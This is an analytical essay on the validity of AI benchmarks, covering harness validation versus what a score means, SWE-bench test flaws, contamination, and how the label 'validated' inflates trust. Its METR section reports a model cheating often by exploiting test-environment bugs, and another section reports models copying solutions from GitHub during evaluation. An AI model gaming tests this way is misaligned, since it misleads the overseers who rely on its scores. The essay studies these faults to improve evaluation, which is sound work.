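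Two measures can correlate and still provide discriminant evidence. Wallach and colleagues suggest comparing a measure of text that demeans social groups with a measure of hostile text. Demeaning text is often hostile, so the two should overlap, and nearly identical or entirely different results would suggest a problem. Similarly, a model that admits its ignorance will decline to answer somewhat more often than one that always bluffs. The developer has to say beforehand how much overlap to expect between honesty and declining, and without a decent theory of honesty in language models, that number will be partly a guess.

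### From the test to the customers

The wording of a question about a ferryman's breakfast in 1840 makes it fairly obvious that nobody knows the answer, but there is no such clue when a customer asks whether a descaling product will damage an aluminium kettle. To check the extrapolation, the developer could have experts review a sample of real conversations and pick out, say, 60 questions to which the model didn't know the answer. If the model admitted this for only 33 of them (55%), the 85% rate does not apply to customers' questions, even allowing for the small sample.

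The decision needs a comparison with the alternatives. Suppose a second version of the model admits ignorance on only 70% of the unanswerable questions but declines just 5% of the answerable ones, and that, unlike in the kettle example, both versions behave with customers as they do in the tests. Of every 1,000 customers' questions, the models can answer 900:

| | First version | Second version |
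|---|---|---|
| Invented answers to the other 100 questions | 15 | 30 |
| Needless refusals among the 900 | 540 | 45 |

A developer who went by the original score would release the first version. That version gives 15 fewer invented answers but 495 more refusals, or 33 extra refusals for each invented answer avoided. That trade might be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but it almost certainly isn't for questions about kettles. The evaluation measures how often each kind of error occurs, but somebody still has to judge how bad each kind is.

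A sound measurement can justify some decisions and not others. Cook and Hatala give the example of the PSA blood test, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it gives many false alarms, leads to unnecessary biopsies and finds cancers that often don't need treatment. They still use the same test to monitor patients after cancer treatment.

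Messick counted the consequences of using a test as part of its validity. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" then covers two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether somebody should use it for a given purpose. A reviewer can keep these questions separate without settling the dispute. Evidence that an "honesty score" reflects honesty would not show that the developer should release the model, and a developer could have good reasons to release a model whose score means very little.

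### What benchmark developers report

Bean and colleagues show how seldom published benchmarks come with this sort of argument. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed those to 522. Then 29 experts read these, rejected some and classified 445 benchmarks by how they defined, sampled and scored what they were meant to measure. The classifications are somewhat rough. On the 46 papers that two reviewers read, their agreement was only a little more than halfway from chance to perfect (a Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524).

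The main results line up with the rows of the developer's table:

- On scoring, 81.3% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching between the response and a stored answer.
- On generalization, 12.3% used nothing but items that were easy to obtain, and another 27.0% used such items in part. Only 16.0% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.
- On explanation, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested. That leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Just 35.2% compared their results with another benchmark of something similar.
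- On extrapolation, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting.

(The paper's recommendations repeat the 47.8% as though it were a share of all the benchmarks, so anyone quoting it should check the base.)

The 53.4% figure for papers that offered some evidence of construct validity is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and stops in 2024, so it provides little evidence about the private evaluations behind today's release decisions, which could be better or worse.

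Stating a rationale is easier than running an experiment that might prove it wrong, but a few researchers have run such experiments. GSM8K is a popular set of school mathematics problems that its creators describe as useful for probing informal reasoning. When other researchers wrote a new set of similar problems, models performed significantly worse on them. Bean and colleagues think this probably means that some of the original problems had leaked into the models' training data, which inflated the scores over time. They still consider GSM8K generally valid for measuring performance on school mathematics, but they have doubts about interpreting its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

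Razeghi and colleagues (2022), cited by Wallach and colleagues, produced discriminant evidence against some claims about mathematical reasoning. They found that a model's results could depend on how often particular numbers appeared in its training data. This frequency should not affect a system that works out the answer, so the finding suggests that memory accounts for part of the score. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which can make problems easier, so the evidence is strongest when the problems are otherwise equally hard.

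Other tests look for construct underrepresentation. *The Benchmark Trap* describes an analysis by Kraft, Simon and Schimmler (2025) of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which contained a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. Even if the harness has no bugs, a high score on such a dataset may be good evidence of what a model knows about Western history but poor evidence of what it knows about the world.

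### Borsboom's objection

Everything so far follows Messick and Kane in treating validity as how well evidence supports an interpretation. Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this view in 2004. They argued that validity is a property of the test, and that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, a thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury rise, and it was valid before anyone had collected evidence for this.

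Borsboom has also complained that Kane's method isn't specific to measurement, since it can support any interpretation of a score with any sort of evidence. This complaint has some merit. An insurer might use a driver's age to predict accidents and defend every step of the argument with excellent data, but age doesn't measure carelessness. Similarly, the 400-question score might predict customer complaints very well without measuring honesty.

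If Borsboom is right, the developer has to ask whether language models have an attribute of honesty about what they know, and whether it causes their scores. Correlations across 30 models become weaker evidence, because a common cause can make two scores rise together. Experiments matter more, and AI developers have an advantage over psychologists, who can't copy a person and alter one of the copies. If training one copy to decline to answer more often raised its score from 85% to 95%, the developer would have shown that something other than honesty can cause a high score. Showing that honesty also causes high scores is harder, because nobody knows how to train a known amount of it.

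The release decision would also need its own defence. On this account, the consequences of using the score, including the 540 needless refusals, do not affect whether the test is valid. This fits Cizek's wish to keep the meaning of a score separate from its use.

The role of system validation would hardly change. The supposed causal path runs from honesty to the model's responses, then to the marks and finally to the score. A harness that reported 85% whatever the model said would break that path near its end, so the stand-in tests are still relevant there, but they can't show that there is such a thing as honesty at the start.

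On Borsboom's view, a test can't be valid if the attribute it is meant to measure doesn't exist. Language models may have only a loose collection of habits, such as declining odd questions, hedging about medicine and apologizing when users object, with no underlying trait that could be called honesty. In that case, no test of their honesty could be valid, however much evidence the developer gathered. The developer could still report that the model declined 85% of one set of questions and 60% of the other, and use both figures to choose between versions of the model.

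## Sorting the faults found in real AI evaluations

The developer of the 400 unanswerable questions encountered three kinds of problem. The code that skipped 40 questions violated its specification. The code that marked dropped calls as invented answers followed its specification, but the specification was inadequate. The model's tendency to decline most questions would have remained however thoroughly the software was tested. Published evaluations have all of these problems, often in the same benchmark, and a reviewer needs to know which of them a validation record could have ruled out.

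### A rule for sorting

Two questions place most faults:

1. Does the harness depart from its own specification? If so, this is a software fault, and competent system validation would catch it.
2. If not, could somebody have written a further requirement that the fault breaks, and tested it with prepared responses before running the model under evaluation? If so, this is a requirement fault. System validation catches it only if somebody writes that requirement.

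Any remaining fault is an interpretation fault. System validation can't detect it, because finding it requires studying the model or deciding what the score should mean.

For the second question, a requirement counts only if a careful person could have written it without knowing about the fault, since anyone who already knows about a fault can write a requirement against it. "A correct answer gets credit however the model words it" qualifies, but "the harness accepts 0.333333 for 1/3 in question 212" doesn't.

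*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a study of AI models that write code, describes a clear software fault. The researchers sampled 50 tasks from SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark, and gave their own evaluator the known-correct solution to each. It marked 23 of them (46%) as failing. In nine of those cases, the evaluator had used a general Python testing tool on Django and SymPy, which have their own testing tools. The researchers caution that the 46% describes their evaluator and should not be read as the benchmark's defect rate. They repaired the evaluator and kept only tasks whose known-correct solutions passed. Checking an evaluator with known-correct solutions is the stand-in test again, with correct patches in place of prepared answers.

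### SWE-bench Verified: what people checked in 2024

Each SWE-bench task comes from a problem that programmers had already reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a change to the code, called a patch. The harness then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees, and the patch must pass both. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. The second already passes on the old code, and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything else.

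The original programmers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check their own fixes, so a different fix that works just as well may fail. According to *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks for this and other problems, with three people reviewing each task. They rated, from 0 to 3, how badly the task description left out necessary information and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the worst of the three ratings and discarded any task that reached 2 on either scale or had another major problem. That removed 68.3% of the tasks and left about 540, from which OpenAI chose 500.

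OpenAI called the result a "human-validated subset" whose tasks its reviewers had "verified to be non-problematic". Both "validated" and "verified" here mean that people had read the tasks and found no serious fault. The SWE-bench website makes the slightly stronger claim that the reviewers ensured "the test patches are correct".

Some of the work was closer to system validation. Under the old setup, tests could fail regardless of the patch, so OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators built a new harness that runs the tasks in standardized containers. The research organization Epoch AI later used "validated" in another sense. According to its *SWE-bench Verified*, it runs only the 484 tasks "validated on our infrastructure", which presumably means that the reference solutions pass on its machines.

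The best result for OpenAI's GPT-4o model rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened one. To check whether this was simply because the screened tasks were easier, OpenAI compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty. Average scores rose among these too, as one would expect if the screening had removed impossible tasks rather than hard ones.

### The audit of February 2026

By early 2026 the best score had moved only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), it took the 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious problems in at least 59.4%, which works out at 82 tasks. In 49 of these the tests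 enforced one particular way of writing the solution. In 26 they checked for things that the description never mentioned, and the other seven had assorted problems. (OpenAI's summary describes all 82 as having tests that reject correct solutions.)

One task is to show Python type hints in diagrams that a program draws. The test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a patch that solves the problem with a function of another name fails before any test runs. Another task's description covers only one of three bugs that the original programmers fixed together, but the tests check all three.

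The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model kept failing them. If the other 362 tasks were all sound, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82/500, or 16.4%. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models judge all 500 tasks, and flagged 23% as having tests that demand more than the description states. On a separate sample already labelled by human reviewers, the two models flagged 89% of the flawed tasks and 4% of the sound ones, although that sample was mostly clear cases.

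Flawed tests are requirement faults. The harness met its specification by running the tests it had and counting the passes. Giving it known-correct patches exposed the wrong testing tool in the earlier example, but it wouldn't expose flawed tests, because the original fix passes the tests that its own programmers wrote for it. An empty patch wouldn't expose them either, because it fails as it should. The missing requirement is something like "any patch that solves the problem as described will pass". An evaluator can test that before running any model. An engineer who has seen neither the tests nor the original fix writes a patch from the description, other engineers confirm that it works, and the harness grades it.

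This requirement arguably wasn't missing, since OpenAI had asked its reviewers in 2024 whether the tests rejected valid solutions. But the case shows that a requirement also needs a test that can fail. The reviewers rated the tests, which meant imagining other solutions, but the procedure didn't have them write and run any.

Aggarwal and Hu point out that a patch may fail because it is wrong or because it is right and the test is too strict, so failing patches alone don't identify the flawed tests either. They had a language model loosen the unstated demands in the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed, and 61% passed. But looser tests also let wrong patches pass. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. The 61% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the share of rejected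 patches that were correct.

### Tasks that the models had already seen

The February audit also found that three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had seen some of the benchmark's tasks in training. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question them about every task, changing its approach over 15 turns, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. OpenAI had first become suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests need a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django might have added such a parameter around version 4.1.

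This contamination is an interpretation fault. Suppose two models submit the same patch, but one worked it out and the other remembered it. The harness correctly gives both patches the same grade. Testing the harness with prepared responses cannot reveal this difference, because it lies in how the model arrived at its response. In Messick's terms, memory is a source of construct-irrelevant variance, and detecting it requires experiments on the model, such as OpenAI's questioning or a fresh set of tasks.

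Contamination can reasonably be called a requirement fault, because a developer could require that no task was public before the model's training ended, and could often check this from dates. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks, so a strict reviewer might have rejected the benchmark on the day it came out. But that requirement would exclude all of SWE-bench, which consists of public fixes. It also covers only exposure. A model may have seen a fix and retained nothing, or may remember a fix it could have written anyway. An evaluator can't learn from testing the harness how much of the score came from memory, and anyone who reads the score as a measure of programming ability needs to know that.

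Flawed tests make contamination worse. A model that has never seen the diagram task has to guess the name `get_annotation`, while one that remembers the fix doesn't. If no model could pass the 82 flawed tasks without luck or memory, a model that solved everything else would score 418/500, or 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9%, so better programming could raise scores only slightly. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

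### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks. When a task description was incomplete, experts added the missing information instead of discarding the task. The 731 public tasks come from projects whose licences are meant to deter companies from training on the code, and Scale AI called the benchmark "contamination-resistant by design".

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it. In July 2026, its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that frontier models had gone from passing 23.3% of the public tasks to 80.3% in eight months, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken (27.4% of the 731). A separate review by five engineers per task found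 249 broken (34.1%).

The 30% is OpenAI's own estimate, and OpenAI sells models that the benchmark ranks. The estimate also depends on the filter, since neither review covered the tasks the filter had passed.

Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% is 587 tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so the model passed at least 56 broken ones. If 249 were broken, it passed at least 105. Some broken tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark. On other broken tasks, a model may have guessed what the tests required or found the answer somewhere.

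The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

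Looking up a solution during the test is a requirement fault because the lookup passes through the test environment. The developer can require that the model reach nothing outside the task and check this with a simple script that tries to connect elsewhere. Remembering the solution from training is an interpretation fault, even though it may produce an identical patch.

Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and Reflection AI, have since gone through all 731 tasks and repaired or removed 480 of them, or 66%. That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because it includes small repairs such as running fewer irrelevant tests. Sorted by its main defect, a task most often had something wrong with its grading code or environment (247 tasks), and these were broadly software faults. For instance, the old grading code couldn't apply the hidden tests if a model had edited a file that those tests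 also changed, which cost two models 44 runs. Another 212 tasks had requirement faults:

- In 141, the tests demanded something that the instructions didn't state.
- In 34, the tests were too weak.
- In 22, the instructions gave away part of the solution or the tests.
- In 15, the instructions contradicted the tests.

(The remaining 21 fit no category.) To pass one task, a program had to report an application as "Sample", although the instructions pointed towards "Sample.app". No model setup had solved the task before the researchers added the missing detail, and all five setups they tried afterwards solved it.

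The team gave each repaired instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and included the repair in the new version only if that engineer's patch passed the hidden tests. This check can expose an unstated requirement, which most other checks can't. For example, the Center for AI Safety validated its setup in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by reproducing a score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. A matching score is good evidence that the software works as OpenAI's did, but a faithful copy of the benchmark includes the same flawed tests.

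On the 642 tasks that remain, the best system now solves 99.4%. The repairs did not remove contamination, because the original fixes were public before the companies trained these models. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their precautions stop a model from looking up answers but not from recalling memorized ones. The grading may now be very accurate, but how much of the 99.4% reflects programming skill is still unknown.

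### The time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

A June 2026 measurement by METR raises a different problem. People can agree on everything that happened and still not know what the score is.

The measure is again the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which METR expects an agent to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. The human times come mostly from skilled people whom METR pays to do the tasks. The figure describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent runs, and the agent usually works several times faster than people do. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and considers results above 16 hours unreliable with the current set.

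The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and it cheated a great deal. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task disallows. METR detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model that it had tested with the same scaffold. What to do with the cheating runs then made an enormous difference:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon |
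|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | About 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discard them | About 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

Suppose the log for one task shows two honest successes, one honest failure and three runs in which the model cheated. The success rate is 2/6 (33%) if cheating counts as failure, 2/3 (67%) if the cheating runs are excluded, and 5/6 (83%) if cheating counts as success. The log is accurate and the division is correct in all three cases. A more detailed log wouldn't help, because nobody disputes what the model did.

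The rates differ because they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the model did the task as instructed. It may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might have succeeded honestly if it had tried. Discarding the cheating runs assumes that honest attempts would have gone about as well as the runs that remain, which is doubtful if the model cheats mainly when it is stuck. It also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting cheating as success shows how often the model got a passing result by any means, which might be useful for studying how models get around controls but is a poor measure of software skill.

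Choosing among these treatments requires interpretation, so validating the software can't settle the choice. Other parts of the problem are easier to test. The weaknesses that let the model cheat are requirement faults if a scripted agent could have found them beforehand. METR finds cheating through automatic searches and human review. It could test that process by planting known examples of cheating, but it couldn't test for tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

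METR did have a written rule, and a validator could confirm that it followed the rule. A fixed rule also stops an evaluator from picking whichever figure looks best. But following it consistently doesn't show that 11.3 hours describes what GPT-5.6 Sol can do, and METR doesn't claim that it does. It states that none of the figures is a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. METR still concluded that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones at software and research tasks, but it relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

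Even if the figure were undisputed, it would apply mainly to software work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times lower when models have to operate a computer by sight. Reading 11.3 hours as the length of office task the model can handle is a separate mistake of interpretation.

### The faults by class, and some disputes

| Fault | Class | What could reveal it |
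|---|---|---|
| An evaluator runs Django's tests with the wrong tool | Software | Known-correct patches |
| Grading code can't apply the hidden tests after a model edits a shared file | Software | A correct patch that edits such a file |
| METR's code applies a penalty missing from its stated method (corrected in March 2026) | Software | Simulated results with a known time horizon |
| Tests demand a function name that the description omits | Requirement | A patch by an engineer who hasn't seen the tests |
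| Tests miss part of the problem | Requirement | A deliberately incomplete patch |
| A model can look up the solution during the test | Requirement | A script that tries to connect elsewhere |
| A model remembers the solution from training | Interpretation | Questioning the model, or new tasks |
| Cheating runs support three different time horizons | Interpretation | An argument about what the figure should mean |

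Several of these classifications are debatable. Calling flawed tests a requirement fault assumes that engineers can agree on which patches are correct. They would probably agree about `get_annotation`, but they might not about a test that requires results in a certain order, because some would consider that order an obvious convention and others an arbitrary choice. Aggarwal and Hu's two judges agreed on SWE-bench Verified tasks much more often than chance but far from always (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement). When competent people can't agree on whether a patch solves the problem, they are disputing what "solving" means, and the fault is closer to one of interpretation.

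One could classify the METR case the other way, as a missing requirement, because all three figures would be the same in an environment that made cheating impossible. That is a good reason to tighten the environment for the next model, but it doesn't help with the runs METR already had, and a capable model may still find a weakness that no tester anticipated.

Some people would sort the faults differently from the start. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, divides evaluations of AI agents into stages: generating the tasks, simulating the users or surroundings, and judging the results. He proposes that validity shrinks at each stage, so that an evaluation that keeps 70%, 80% and 75% of the "valid signal" ends with at most

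0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

or 42%. Caban presents this as a heuristic, which is wise, because it isn't obvious that validity comes in fractions that multiply. Sorting by stage does help to locate a fault. It is less helpful for deciding what evidence to ask for, since the judging stage can contain both a parser that misreads answers and a test that rejects correct ones.

Whether a fault is a software fault or a requirement fault depends heavily on the specification. If SWE-bench is specified to run a given set of tests and count the passes, a test that requires `get_annotation` is a requirement fault. If it is specified to give credit to every patch that solves the problem, the same test is a software fault, because the harness doesn't meet its specification. Two careful reviewers could therefore classify the test differently, and they would have to check what the developer wrote down to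 settle the disagreement.

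## How the confusion inflates trust, and how to report the two claims separately

Most readers of the developer's report won't open the test records or sort the faults. They will see a score of 85% and the word "validated", and use those to decide how strongly to believe that the model is honest about the limits of its knowledge. A rough calculation shows how much the word can mislead them.

### How much trust the validation earns

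Suppose that before any validation there is a 0.80 chance that the harness works. If it does work, there is a 0.50 chance that the score supports the conclusion about honesty. A score from a broken harness doesn't support the conclusion, even if the conclusion happens to be true. The chance that a reader can rely on the score is therefore

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The developer then validates the harness thoroughly, which raises the chance that it works to 0.99. The questions still measure whatever they measured before, so warranted trust becomes

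0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495

Validating the software was worthwhile because it added almost ten percentage points. But a reader who takes "validated" to cover both the software and the conclusion has 0.99 confidence in the conclusion, twice what the evidence warrants. More software testing can't close that gap, because even a perfect harness would give only 1.00 × 0.50 = 0.50.

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. If s is the chance that the score supports the conclusion when the harness works, the confused reader's belief is too high by a factor of 1/s, so the error grows as the interpretation gets weaker. When s = 0.9, the reader overestimates by about 11%, which hardly matters, but when s = 0.1, the belief is ten times too high.

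Once the harness works well, the developer can change warranted trust much more by studying the interpretation than by working further on the harness. Good evidence that raised s from 0.50 to 0.80 would raise warranted trust to 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.79. Unfavorable evidence is also useful. The developer in the example found that the model declines 60% of the questions it can answer, which should lower s to well below 0.50.

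This product follows the ordinary rule for the probability that two things are both true. It has a firmer basis than the one Caban uses for the stages of an evaluation, because it doesn't assume that the parts fail independently. The 0.50 already applies only to a working harness.

A reader might reasonably give the developer some credit for being careful, since people who validate their software may also choose better questions. But this is a guess about the developer's habits, and even raising s to 0.60 would only bring trust to 0.594, far below 0.99.

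### How trust passes from the software to the conclusion

This often happens through editing. An engineer writes "we validated the harness". A manager shortens this to "our validated evaluation" in a summary, and the public announcement then reads "validated results show that the model knows its limits". Each version looks like a harmless paraphrase of the one before, and nobody has to intend to mislead.

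*Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, describes a similar drift from narrow tests to broad claims. It warns that even rigorous benchmarks can mislead, and its example is again GPQA, which people use to support inflated claims about reasoning. The brief is not about the word "validated", but the problem it describes is closely related, because a rigorous test makes the broad claim sound better supported than it is.

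Consistency also encourages misplaced trust. If the developer grades the stored responses ten times and gets 85.0% each time, the harness looks like a good instrument. But a grader can be consistently wrong. In Caban's example, a grader that searches for the word "Paris" accepts "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as a correct answer about France every time. With only one grader, no measure of agreement between graders could expose the fault. In one study that Caban cites, word-matching graders of this kind agreed with people hardly more than chance (a kappa of 0.049), while two people agreed closely with each other (0.835).

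A wrong answer key can distort other measures as well. Princeton University researchers found this in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When an agent confidently solved a task but the key wrongly marked it as a failure, the agent looked overconfident. After the researchers restricted the test to tasks without known grading errors, almost every agent's confidence predicted its success better.

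The sheer amount of documentation can impress people too. Suppose the validation record for the 400-question harness runs to 300 pages. To judge how much those pages say about honesty, a reader can ask how likely the same results would be if the model were honest and if it merely declined most questions. The stand-in tests would pass equally often in both cases, because they don't involve the real model. Each test therefore multiplies the odds that the score reflects honesty by exactly 1:

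new odds = old odds × 1 × 1 × … × 1 = old odds

After 300 pages, the 0.50 is still 0.50.

In one psychology study, better documentation came with less evidence about measurement. *Measurement reliability, construct validity, and transparent reporting* (Goos, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) compared original studies with their repetitions in Many Labs, a series of projects in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known experiments. The repetitions followed detailed written protocols and gave all the information needed to reuse a measure in about half of cases, compared with 5.2% for the original articles. Yet only 8% of the repetitions' eligible measures came with existing evidence about their quality, compared with 24% in the originals, though some of the laboratories may have assumed that readers would look this up in the original articles. A protocol can specify exactly how to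 give a questionnaire without providing any evidence that it measures what its name suggests.

If a report has only one place to sign, each signature covers the whole report. A software quality reviewer checks every requirement against its test, finds them all in order and signs. That signature also covers the sentence about honesty, which the reviewer had no means of checking and may not have noticed. It would be just as bad for a psychologist's signature to cover the handling of dropped calls.

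Change control inflates trust more slowly. After learning that the model declines so many questions it can answer, the developer wants to add answerable questions to the evaluation. This requires a new question file, new requirements, repeated tests and a new version number, and the scores will no longer be comparable with those of earlier releases. Keeping the old evaluation requires no work, so the developer keeps it, and every year its growing record of approved reviews makes it look better established.

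Change control is still worth keeping, because it exists to stop people from altering a working system by accident. But the change procedure should accept "this test doesn't measure what people use it for" as a reason for a change. The developer can run the old and revised tests side by side for one or two releases, so that people can still compare new models with old ones.

### Evidence that people make this mistake

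Psychology is a good place to look for the mistake because its researchers have long had separate words for consistency (reliability) and validity. Flake, Pek and Hehman (2017), in *Construct Validation in Social and Personality Research*, examined 35 articles from a leading journal and found 433 scales, or sets of questions meant to measure something such as life satisfaction. Of the 301 scales with more than one question, 124 had no cited source or were described as the authors' own. A reliability figure was the only evidence of quality for 97 of those 124 (78.2%), and for 61.1% of the scales with a cited source.

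The figure was nearly always coefficient alpha, which summarizes how well the questions in a test agree with one another. In its standardized form, for k questions with an average correlation of r, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Long tests get high alpha values almost automatically. If a developer gave the 400 questions to many models and found an average correlation of only 0.05 between questions, alpha would be 20/20.95, or about 0.95. Most researchers would call that excellent, although any two questions have very little in common.

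Reporting only reliability is different from believing that it proves validity. Some authors may have known that they needed more evidence and left it out, and an article cited as the source of a scale may contain better evidence. Flake and colleagues also looked only at the articles' Method sections. Their clearest evidence of an actual mistake comes from 22 cases in which authors had merged several scales or sets of items into one. In 18 of these, the only justification was alpha. These authors inferred that the items measured the same thing because the answers were consistent, but alpha can be high even when the questions measure unrelated things. A review of questionnaires for young people living with HIV, *A conceptualization and psychometric evaluation of positive psychological outcome measures*, found some equally direct cases, in which researchers had adapted or translated a questionnaire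 and cited its alpha as evidence of validity as well as reliability.

The mistake can make measures look much better than they are. *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology* assessed 26 scales using data from 144,496 experimental sessions. On internal consistency alone, 23 scales (88%) appeared to have good validity. Only one (4%) did after further checks, such as whether people's scores stayed stable over time and whether the questions worked the same way for men and women. The full set of checks is demanding, and even the scale that passed might not measure the attribute it is named after.

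Researchers may also choose questions for their consistency, and *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* argues that this emphasis harms validity. A developer who kept dropping whichever of the 400 questions agreed least with the rest might end up with only questions about breakfast.

Goos and colleagues' results are a reason not to overstate the problem. Only about a third of the multi-question measures in the original studies came with a reliability figure. In that sample, the usual fault was offering no evidence, which is a different problem.

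None of this shows how readers respond to a label, and experiments on that question have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, reports that early research on online shops found no effect of labels on trust, but later research found a large one. It also cites an experiment in which labels made people trust AI more. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2024 study in which AI certification labels had no effect.

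Both papers mention a "trust tipping point" as a possible explanation, but they describe it differently. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, labels raise trust in a system only until it seems trustworthy enough. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and less well at both extremes. The accounts differ on the least trustworthy systems, where an undeserved label would do the most harm.

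*Formal verification for robo-advisors* is the closest parallel to a validated harness. Formal verification proves mathematically that software meets its specification, so a claim of formal verification is only about the software. A robo-advisor is a program that gives investment advice, and verifying the program doesn't make its advice good. The paper's subtitle is "Irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior?" If the answer is yes, asking readers how much they trust an evaluation could miss the effect of a "validated" label, because people may act on the label without reporting more trust.

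In another study, *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, people judged a car's AI much the same in a set of scenarios whether it was described as "trustworthy" or "reliable". This fits the idea that people don't distinguish such words carefully. But the scenarios only compared the two labels with each other, so they can't show whether having a label raises trust.

These experiments concern shops, investment programs, cars and AI products. None of them varied the word "validated" in the report of an AI evaluation, so the claim that it inflates trust there is inferred from similar cases. An experimenter could test it fairly easily by giving three groups reports of the 400-question result that differ only in wording. The first would not mention validation, the second would say "we validated the harness" and the third would say "our validated evaluation". Each group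 would estimate the chance that the harness counted correctly and the chance that the model is honest about its limits. Some increase in trust would be justified, as in the rise from 0.40 to 0.495. A much larger rise in the honesty estimate would show the mistake, particularly in the group that read "our validated evaluation".

### Would a competent reviewer be misled?

A reader could fairly object that a competent reviewer would not believe 0.99, because anyone who reads the list of requirements for the 400-question harness can see that none of them mentions honesty. On this view, only a careless reader would believe the inflated figure, and developers shouldn't have to rewrite their reports for such readers.

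The objection is probably right about reviewers who know both fields and have time to read the record, but such reviewers may be scarce. The articles that Flake and colleagues examined had all passed peer review at a leading psychology journal. They also cite a 2008 survey of doctoral training in psychology, in which only 20–24% of departments, depending on the topic, offered a full course on a subject such as test construction, and 20–42% taught nothing on some measurement topics. Training may have improved since then, but if many psychologists haven't studied measurement, it would be surprising if most software reviewers had.

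Judging whether evidence fits a claim is also harder than checking that the evidence exists. Caban and three language models independently read 55 papers relevant to the evaluation of AI agents. They agreed well on which agreement statistic, if any, each paper reported (0.834, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on whether the statistic suited the study (0.536). With only one human reader, this is weak evidence about human reviewers, but it is consistent with the difference between checking a software record and judging an interpretation.

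A report also has readers who aren't reviewers. Stanford HAI says that people are already making important decisions about AI regulation, funding and deployment based on questionable interpretations of benchmark results. A competent reviewer can reject 0.99, but to get to 0.495 they need some idea of how well the score supports the conclusion, and they can't get that from the word "validated". If the report has no evidence on that, the reviewer has to guess.

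### Two statements instead of one

The developer can avoid most of this by replacing "the evaluation was validated" with two statements, one about the harness and one about the score. Each names its object, its evidence, its limits and the person who answers for it. For the 400 questions, the statement about the harness mainly adds limits and a signature to what the passed tests already entitled the developer to say:

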